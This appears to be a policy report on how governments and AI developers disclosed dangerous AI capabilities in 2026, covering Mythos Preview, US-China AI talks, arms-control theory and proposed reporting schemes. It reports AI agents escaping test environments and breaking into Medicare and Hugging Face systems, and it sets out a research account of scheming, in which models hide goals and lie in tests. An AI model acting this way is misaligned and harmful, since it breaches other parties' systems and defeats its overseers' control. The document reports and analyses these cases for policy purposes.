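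### A breach that Australia heard about late

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tougher rules.

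Australian officials had no chance to secure the portal beforehand, and for about three months they could not investigate or warn anyone. For comparison, California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. How much such a deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about another incident that summer. In July it disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. The distinction matters for disclosure because a government told only what a model can do may concentrate on who gets access after release, while both breaches involved systems the developer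 was running itself.

### Which changes came from disclosure

| Who told whom | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic told US officials about Mythos Preview, by April 7 | Agencies sought access, and officials discussed a channel with China | Earlier AI attacks and tests, and the value of the model itself |
| Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 reached the US government, by June 12 | The directive against both models, then limits on GPT-5.6 | The feud with Anthropic and possible fears about China |
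| Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, July 28 | The designers withdrew HAWK the next day | Very little |
| Three developers told the NSA and CAISI about progress on encryption, from the summer | A reported request to pause, then the December 2 guidance | The quantum threat, the NSA's own tests and public rumours |
| Australia learned of the Medicare breach, September | Plans for tougher rules | The breach itself |

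The encryption case is the best evidence that a private warning can prompt a government to act, because the agencies cited the disclosures as a reason to hurry. The disclosures probably explain the agencies' urgency better than their policy, since the June deadlines already required a move to the same standards. The NSA had also spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards, according to Faisal, so it might have reached similar conclusions without the disclosures. Rumours in late November that AI was close to cracking encryption may have affected the date of the public warning, but the NSA's reported request to the companies came before the rumours.

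The Mythos disclosure is the hardest to separate from lobbying. In 2025, Anthropic had called for the government to be able to assess powerful models quickly, and after the company's April warning the administration moved in that direction. The warning gave officials new information and also strengthened Anthropic's case for a policy it already wanted. But any influence the company gained did not let it control how officials used that information. Anthropic had not wanted the June directive. It supports a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, and it said the directive did not meet that standard.

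The public record also omits private warnings until someone reveals them. Anyone compiling this table in mid-November would have left out the encryption reports, although the companies had been talking to the NSA since the summer.

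## How China and rival developers responded to American AI disclosures

Anthropic briefed American officials privately on Mythos Preview, but Chinese officials had to rely on what the company published. They had also relied on public information in the mid-2010s, when a program from a Google-owned laboratory beat the world's best players of Go, a board game invented in China, and the Pentagon announced that it would build its future forces around autonomy and AI. Many writers credit these events with starting China's push into AI.

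### AlphaGo and the third offset

Google's DeepMind laboratory published a paper on its Go program, AlphaGo, in January 2016. That March AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in May 2017 a stronger version won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one. Two months later China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

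The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" and put the Chinese audience for the match against Lee Sedol at more than 280 million. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on politicians. Kai-Fu Lee invests in Chinese AI companies and professors compete for research money, so all three had reason to make the field look urgent. Companies certainly responded, and in 2016 the internet company Tencent started building its own Go program, which won an international computer tournament the following March. Its engineers had DeepMind's published method as well as the news of the victory, so it is impossible to say how far they would have got with the news alone.

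The government's plans are harder to credit to AlphaGo because they had started earlier. In July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol lost, the State Council had named AI as a priority in its Internet Plus programme. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, two months after the match, which left little time to write one from scratch. The science minister said in March 2017 that officials were drafting the larger plan, so Ke Jie's defeat that May can't have prompted it. AlphaGo probably helped Chinese AI researchers as the American satellite announcement had helped Korolev, by giving people with existing projects a better argument for funding.

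Pentagon officials, unlike DeepMind, wanted to influence rivals. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an effort to restore America's technological lead, soon known as the third offset. The first two had used nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons to make up for larger Soviet forces. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, said in speeches that the new effort would rely heavily on AI and on people working closely with machines. He also said the Pentagon would reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and hide others for use in war.

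In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing, Elsa Kania found that officers had followed the third offset closely and that AlphaGo had persuaded many of them that AI could help commanders make decisions. They may well have believed this, but citing an American threat also helps officers ask for money, as it helped the Soviet biologists.

Chinese engineers were also already doing similar work. In November 2016 a Chinese state company showed a swarm of 67 small drones. The Pentagon published film of its own swarm of 103 in January 2017, and the Chinese company flew 119 that June. The film may have influenced the number of drones more than the decision to build them. Nobody had asked China to hold back, and neither AlphaGo nor the third offset visibly led it to do so.

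### First reactions to Mythos

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April 2026, found few who loudly doubted them, although many questioned the company's motives. One outlet for startup founders imagined Anthropic collecting protection money from companies that wanted their software checked. It also warned that if the best models were no longer for sale, developers who were behind could not train on those models' answers and would find it much harder to catch up.

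China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC had the more practical complaint that members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to repair their systems, while Chinese security firms had to find flaws themselves. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which the model had found serious flaws. The complaint is only partly right, since anyone can install a published fix for that software. But attackers could study a fix as soon as Chinese users could install it, and no Glasswing partner was likely to check software used only in China.

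At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model, and the company refused. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had organised the meeting as an unofficial dialogue, which sometimes prepares the way for government talks. According to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing the New York Times, the request alarmed the White House National Security Council, and American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

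That judgement comes from unnamed officials on one side. Even if they are right, the request doesn't show what the Chinese government wanted. With access, its specialists could have repaired Chinese systems, searched for weaknesses in American ones or collected answers to train a Chinese model. Anthropic could not easily have allowed the first use while preventing the others. The disclosure therefore gave China good reason to worry about its own software, but no access to the tool that American companies were using to fix theirs.

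By August, Chinese officials worried that someone could use models like Mythos as a weapon against China, and they questioned why Anthropic denied the country access for ordinary purposes. *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, attributes these views to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Wu Xinbo, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the concern about Anthropic was part of a wider fear that American AI companies would share customers' data with their government or military.

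Anthropic's politics made it harder for Chinese readers to accept its warnings as neutral. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had campaigned to keep advanced chips out of China, and the company had blocked Chinese-controlled firms from its services in 2025. On August 30 a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. The account, which often signals official thinking, called for a scientific definition of AI safety that both countries could accept, ChinaTalk reported.

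Some Chinese researchers drew a more combative conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes a widely read September blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his programming skills within a year, but thought slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. In the race models, this combination of high enmity and little faith in a rival's restraint leads to less safety. Zhang found the online comments overwhelmingly supportive, although the commenters may not represent their colleagues.

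### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi discussed an emergency line for AI when they met near San Francisco in 2023, before Mythos, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Biden's former adviser Jake Sullivan said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

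In their official summaries, both governments called the talks constructive, but they announced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The article also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation, while White House and State Department officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies led the American one. China seems to have treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, while the Americans wanted to discuss particular dangers. The contact had some value, because in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

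Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and cited Mythos as an example of how fast the models were improving. Trump was less enthusiastic, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while the countries were competing.

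Several Chinese experts had already called for such talks. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a researcher at a state academy called in January for the talks to be revived, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a well-connected think tank, used Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing.

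The larger change was in Washington, where the Trump administration had shown little interest in the talks before April. Mythos may therefore have influenced US–China diplomacy mostly by changing the minds of American officials, who then found some Chinese experts already willing to talk. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how much its leaders' views had changed since Geneva.

### What September achieved

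Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but officials were still waiting at the end of August. On September 20 he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

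Xi arrived in Washington three days later. After the visit, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and had agreed to establish an incident channel for telling each other about dangerous AI events. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both points. So there is little doubt that an agreement existed, but accounts differ on what it amounted to.

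- Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Mills described a plan to discuss an incident mechanism, which is less than an agreement to establish one.
- CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.
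- The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts thought the AI channel might matter more than the trade deals.
- Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. He added that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

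Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. It was written on September 25, the same day the White House published its list of results and before Xinhua confirmed them. On a smaller matter, the White House said both governments had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording.

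In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that before a US-China incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would likely be used if an AI agent entered computer systems in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

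The channel as announced covers incidents rather than capabilities. A developer that discovered a model could break an important form of encryption would have no incident to report until somebody used the model or lost control of it. The September agreement did not commit either government to the kind of advance disclosure that Anthropic made in April. The agreement resembles the missile-launch notices of 1988 in this respect.

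### The November meeting

Bessent wanted the next round to go further, and said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

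Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to conventional war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report of a more general remark by Xi, that the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

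Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it. Neither government has explained what would count as a major operation, what the human would have to do, or how anyone would check. The meeting produced another shared principle but little sign of the practical work Bessent had described. None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the incident channel. Trump used the regional summit there to reject international regulation of AI.

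### Did anyone slow down?

China's government and companies became more cautious about releasing models. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met leading developers to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautioned that the scope of the limits was undecided and that they might never take effect. In October, the ministry published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

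Developers were already changing what they released. Before the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available for download in August, it reviewed the model's security and told organisations about flaws in their systems. This was a modest version of what Anthropic had done with Glasswing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in November Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private.

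Ding and Anderson reported that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, took a similar approach with its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Its earlier Kimi K3 raised concern when it broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Moonshot has let people download and modify its models, so some users may be able to restore abilities that the company reduces.

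These steps don't amount to slower research, and Mythos was only one possible reason for them. Ding and Anderson report that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave Chinese companies a more immediate reason to be careful. Charles Li, an analyst who follows cyber activity in the region, thinks the government increasingly sees hacking skills as strategic assets, which would mean China is keeping a weapon for itself. Caution and strategic advantage would lead to the same export ban, so outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was behind it.

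American developers kept going too. In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI started a programme to give vetted security specialists wider access to its models' hacking abilities. A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered them a version of GPT-5.4 designed for security work. Mythos may have sped up that release, but the idea of restricting dangerous skills to trusted users already existed.

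GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI called "even more capable" broke into Hugging Face in July (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI was clearly still building models that could hack. In May, Bessent had predicted that OpenAI's next release would bring a large jump and that Google's would follow within months, which suggests that both were well advanced before they could have learned much from Anthropic.

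In a later essay, Amodei proposed that developers in democracies slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allowed. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. News of Chinese progress could therefore undermine American restraint even if Chinese models were still some way behind.

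### Matching and copying

On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of web programming, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That leaderboard doesn't measure hacking. But in June a co-founder of Z.ai had predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year, and in July ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, an Australian newsletter, mentioned estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be only four months away.

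Kimi K3 is weak evidence of a Chinese response to Mythos. Chinese developers had been releasing better models every few months for years, and three months is a short time to plan, train and test a model of that size in response to a rival's announcement. Anthropic had also said that Mythos's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which Moonshot was pursuing anyway. Mythos may have encouraged or discouraged Chinese investors and engineers. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair" and that leading laboratories lacked computing power.

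In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. Anthropic separately accused developers including Alibaba's Qwen team of distillation. After Kimi K3 came out, Bessent suggested sanctions against companies that had stolen American technology. China denies the accusations, and its Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in response.

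Even if the accusations are true, they are weak evidence of the effect of disclosure, because few outsiders could collect answers from Mythos Preview. The science office made its accusation in the same month as the announcement, so it must have been describing earlier campaigns against models already on sale. Fable 5 gave outsiders more to copy starting in June, although a weaker model answered users' cybersecurity questions. If Chinese developers distilled Anthropic's models, they gained much more from its commercial releases than from its warning about the model it withheld.

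### Other reasons for the talks

Trade explains much of the timetable. The leaders already planned to meet and had a truce over tariffs and rare earths to extend. Bessent, Greer and He, who handled the AI talks, were also the main trade negotiators, and the White House announced the incident channel alongside coal purchases and tariff reductions. Both governments needed something to announce from a state visit with no major breakthrough. But they could have chosen something other than AI, so trade doesn't fully explain why they added it to the agenda in May after two years without formal talks.

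Export controls are a weaker explanation for China's agreement to discuss safety. Chinese negotiators had wanted to discuss the controls in Geneva, but in September they accepted a dialogue that did not cover them. On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rented in foreign data centres. If China had agreed to the talks in the hope of getting better chips, it had gained little by then, though it might still have expected concessions later.

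The AI accidents of mid-2026 explain the September agreement better than Mythos does. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) described Bessent's proposal alongside reports from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests. A line for reporting incidents directly addresses such break-ins, but it does much less about a company that keeps a dangerous model under control and refuses to share it. American officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May, before the Hugging Face break-in, so the accidents probably gave an existing idea a clearer purpose.

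China also had its own safety agenda. TC260, the committee that writes its cybersecurity standards, published a framework for AI safety in September 2024. A second version a year later already covered loss of human control and the misuse of open models. Framework 3.0 continues this series, so another revision is not in itself evidence of a response to Mythos. New wording would be better evidence if it dealt with a danger that Anthropic had disclosed and earlier versions had not covered. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, May 2026) cited the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that China seemed to be taking AI risks more seriously. Sheehan based this view on an advisory committee's frank account of weaknesses in Chinese models, and those weaknesses were a domestic reason for tighter rules.

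### Bargaining or alarm

Some Americans suspect that China talks about safety to catch up. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Chinese negotiators say their country is behind, win easier terms and later benefit at American companies' expense. Its examples were China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. As long as American companies were building the most advanced models, China would gain from almost any limit on them, so it gives up little by calling for caution.

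The same newspaper's official sources described shared alarm over Mythos. The Chinese analysts who complained about Glasswing were writing for Chinese readers about Chinese hospitals and banks, with no obvious negotiating purpose. China's restrictions on its own companies are also hard to explain as a trick to slow the Americans. Downloadable models have won China users and influence abroad, and an export ban could drive some of those users back to American suppliers. Chinese leaders might accept that loss because they fear attacks, want to keep the capability to themselves, or both.

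China may be alarmed by American models without becoming more willing to slow down. An official who thinks Mythos could shut down Chinese power stations may want both an emergency line to Washington and a Chinese equivalent of Mythos as soon as possible. Wanting both would fit most of what China did in 2026. The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of China's intentions. If China used it to report an accident with one of its own models that the Americans had not detected, it would be sharing information that a government interested only in catching up would rather keep secret.

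## How AI capabilities differ from earlier weapons as things to disclose

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to tell each other about dangerous AI incidents, but they did not agree to disclose or limit capabilities. Research on earlier weapons suggests why incidents were easier to agree on.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of arms technology, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Nearly all have civilian uses, so a state that promises to limit the weapon must convince others that its civilian work is civilian. This is harder if the military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same factories, are kept in the same places or take little time to convert. Closer inspection can help, but if the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will learn about much more than the weapon they came to check.

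| | Technology has few uses | Technology has many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: limits with few or restricted inspections |
| They are hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: a treaty with close inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no new agreements |

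Limits on missiles were easier to negotiate once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The United States wanted to inspect both as part of a missile freeze, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

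A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but the Reagan administration reported in 1984 that the information revealed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 of 29 cases (some technologies appear twice because they changed over time). However, they devised the theory, rated the technologies and judged the fit themselves. They also count the absence of treaties on motor vehicles as strong support, although few governments probably ever wanted such a treaty.

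### What inspections give away

Transparency can expose a state to attack even if it has kept its promises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to check. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the rival would do better to attack.

Suppose that the two states share benefits worth 10 over the long run. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 6 and the other state 3, and the war destroys the remaining 1. A secret weapons programme costs 0.1 a year and has a 20% chance of success each year. Success would raise what the arming state can expect from 3 to 7. If next year's benefits count for 90% of this year's, a year of cheating is worth

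0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.62.

An agreement can offer the state a reward of at most 1 for complying, which is the amount that peace saves. The state loses this reward if its programme succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if inspectors catch the programme first. If inspectors have a chance τ of catching an unfinished programme, the state's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which exceeds 0.62 only if τ is above about 0.61. But if the inspections also raise the rival's expected payoff from an attack above about 6.3, the agreement fails however well they detect cheating.

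Arms inspections can expose secrets besides cheating, which makes agreements harder to reach. If they revealed only cheating, two states could always find a workable agreement, however tempting the weapon. In Iraq, the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Britain resisted inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. The great powers did limit their large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections.

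### Where AI fits

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that military AI will be as hard to control as cyber weapons. The events of 2026 support their reasoning. A bank and an army can run identical copies of a model in similar data centres. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements that Anthropic would have wanted anyway. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so turning the public version into the more dangerous one required no new factory or design. AI also has many military and civilian uses, and once a model exists, each additional use costs little.

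Training an AI model is easier to observe than running one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A few factories make nearly all the best chips, so governments can count chips as they count missiles. This advantage may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would, in two years, take about 11,000 at the slowest of those rates and fewer than 30 at the fastest. Counting chips also doesn't reveal what a company is training, and an inspector who examined the training itself could learn methods worth copying.

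These theories are about promises to limit a weapon, and a rival has to keep checking that those promises are being kept. Someone warned about a flaw in their own software can check the warning themselves, without inspecting anyone else. AI's similarity to cyber weapons therefore hinders agreements on restraint more than it hinders disclosures meant to improve defence.

### When a company holds the capability

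Governments that built stealth aircraft and tracked submarines already knew what those programmes could do. With AI, officials may depend on a company to tell them, so disclosure can have a larger effect on the home government. The closest precedents are physicists' warnings to governments about atomic bombs in 1939 and 1940. A company can also warn software makers directly about flaws that an intelligence agency might have kept for its own use.

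However, a company cannot promise restraint on behalf of a state. Even if Chinese officials had believed that Anthropic would never attack their power stations, they would still have had to wonder whether the American agencies that wanted its model would. Private ownership should therefore make disclosure more effective at home and less effective with rival states.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists leaks of trade secrets, damage to reputation and legal trouble. For example, showing that a model can work out nuclear secrets might break secrecy laws. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models gave developers another reason to worry. But a government can require its own companies to report, which it can't do with a rival state.

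### When the capability is a file

Unlike a submarine, an AI model can be sent over the internet. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer in a little over two hours. Thieves can learn from an announcement which file is worth stealing, so disclosure is riskier than it was for weapons that a rival had to build.

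Giving up an AI capability is also less likely to reassure others than giving up an earlier weapon. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, journalists could watch the stocks being destroyed. An AI company could delete a model in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not be sure that no copy remained. Barnett therefore argues that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training of an extremely dangerous model than to contain it afterwards.

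The risk of theft is also a reason to warn defenders early. *Coordinated Disclosure* points out that defenders have time only while attackers don't know about a capability or can't access it. A public announcement tells attackers that the capability exists, so how long defenders have then depends on how well the developer guards the model. If a thief may already have a copy, secrecy protects very little, just as hiding the atomic bomb from Stalin protected little once his spies had reported it.

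### When the answer is a patch

Disclosure should work best where others can repair the weakness it reveals. Software makers can often fix a flaw quickly, and an AI developer that reports one keeps the model that found it. A navy that revealed its only way of tracking submarines could not replace that method so easily. The benefit still depends on software makers learning of the flaw before attackers do and on users installing the fix in time.

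Other dangers can't be fixed quickly. For a model that could help someone design a pathogen, *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests better screening by companies that make DNA to order. That screening would take time to develop and wouldn't cover a supplier that refused to take part. Replacing vulnerable encryption will also take years. Developers that disclose such dangers need to do so much earlier, possibly before they are sure the danger is real.

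### Abilities that nobody has found

AI developers often discover what a model can do by testing it, whereas engineers choose a missile's range before they build it. New abilities may go unnoticed for some time, and other people may later get more out of the same model by using better tools or letting it work for longer. Testers can also miss a way around a model's safeguards, as Fable 5's did.

Disclosure is less reliable for AI than for earlier weapons because developers may not know which abilities to look for. A developer can truthfully report everything it knows and still falsely reassure officials. Weapons builders have faced uncertainty too, as with the yield of the first atomic bomb, but those scientists knew they were testing for an explosion.

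Giving outsiders access can reduce the problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers in Britain and the United States found weaknesses in safeguards when Anthropic and OpenAI gave them access to non-public versions. A researcher from the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. The developers could then fix these problems, though the tests could not prove that no others remained.

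### Warnings that also advertise

A company that warns about a powerful model also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Critics in the United States and China questioned Anthropic's motives for the Mythos announcement. This suspicion should make disclosure less effective, particularly with audiences that can't check the claim.

Governments also exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, but an AI company usually has a commercial reason to do so because it wants to sell what it warns about. Anthropic lost some sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, which made its warning more believable, but the publicity may have won it other customers. Evidence that others could test, such as the attack on HAWK, did more to address doubts about the warning.

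A company also has some reason not to exaggerate the danger, because officials may believe the warning and restrict its product.

### A clearing house for warnings

*Coordinated Disclosure*, by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a scheme to address several of these problems. They interviewed 66 experts and based the scheme on how security researchers report software flaws. The finder of a dangerous capability may be the developer, an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the government, who judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders, meaning the agencies, companies and laboratories that can act on the danger.

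In one worked example, an AI company discovers partway through a training run that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

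Much of this resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though the company chose most of the defenders itself. The year's head start may be optimistic. If a rival caught up in four months, Epoch AI's recent estimate of the lag for open models, defenders would have a third of that time.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed that Congress create the coordinator, with an initial budget of about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Congress has not done so, but governments have tried an informal version with some success. In 2026, developers reported their progress on encryption to CAISI and the NSA, and a public warning to network operators followed. However, O'Brien and colleagues wanted an impartial coordinator, and the NSA may sometimes prefer to leave a weakness unrepaired because it also breaks codes.

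### Reporting early signs

Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) that a report of a finished capability comes too late. They proposed breaking each dangerous capability into simpler skills that a model must have first, much as a thief must be able to handle tools and pick locks before robbing a vault. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as they detected it.

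*Precursory Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) uses scheming as its main example, meaning that a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A model must be able to reason about itself before it can reason about the people overseeing it. Later steps include recognising that it could achieve more by hiding its goals, lying about its abilities in tests, and doing so under close supervision. Under the paper's proposal, AI safety institutes would protect reports more strictly as models approached the final step, and would alert each other. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should lead work to agree on the steps.

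Early reports would help most with dangers that take years to fix. They could also reach rivals while the outcome of a race is still uncertain, when Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that openness is safer. However, early reports give a frightened rival more time for sabotage. Abilities can also jump suddenly, as Mythos Preview's skill at attacking Firefox did compared with its predecessor's. The skill that preceded this ability was mostly good programming, which every developer is trying to improve, so an institute that asked for reports of it would receive them constantly.

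The big developers already test for some of these simpler skills, but they appear not to have agreed on a common list or adopted the full reporting scheme. Nobody yet knows whether the scheme would give useful warning.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its rules on companies' internal use of models come closest to advance disclosure. Developers must assess whether such use could cause a catastrophe and send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months.

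Charnock and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what these summaries should say about internal models. They suggest including test results, the tasks a model does, how long it works without human direction and which safeguards the company has tested. Disclosing some of this could make a race worse, because a company that reveals it has moved much of its computing to internal AI research may push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore share such details only with regulators or trusted evaluators.

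Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, a period that could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. The summaries also go to a state emergency office, which can't organise the defence of federal networks. They are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has acted on them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no results yet. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline would help after an accident like the Medicare breach. But it does little to get developers to disclose a dangerous ability in a model they keep under control, because such an ability is not in itself an incident.

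### A line between Washington and Beijing

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where governments can't verify limits on a technology, they may do better to agree on how to behave. The planned US–China incident channel takes this approach. Either government can report that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network without opening a data centre to inspection, but the report comes after the break-in.

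Negotiators could extend the channel to AI capabilities by modelling messages on missile-launch notices. A message might state the kind of danger, whether the developer has secured the model and when it plans a release, without describing how the model works. This would give the other country time to strengthen its defences, but it would also reveal something about who is ahead, and the recipient could not easily check whether the model was secure.

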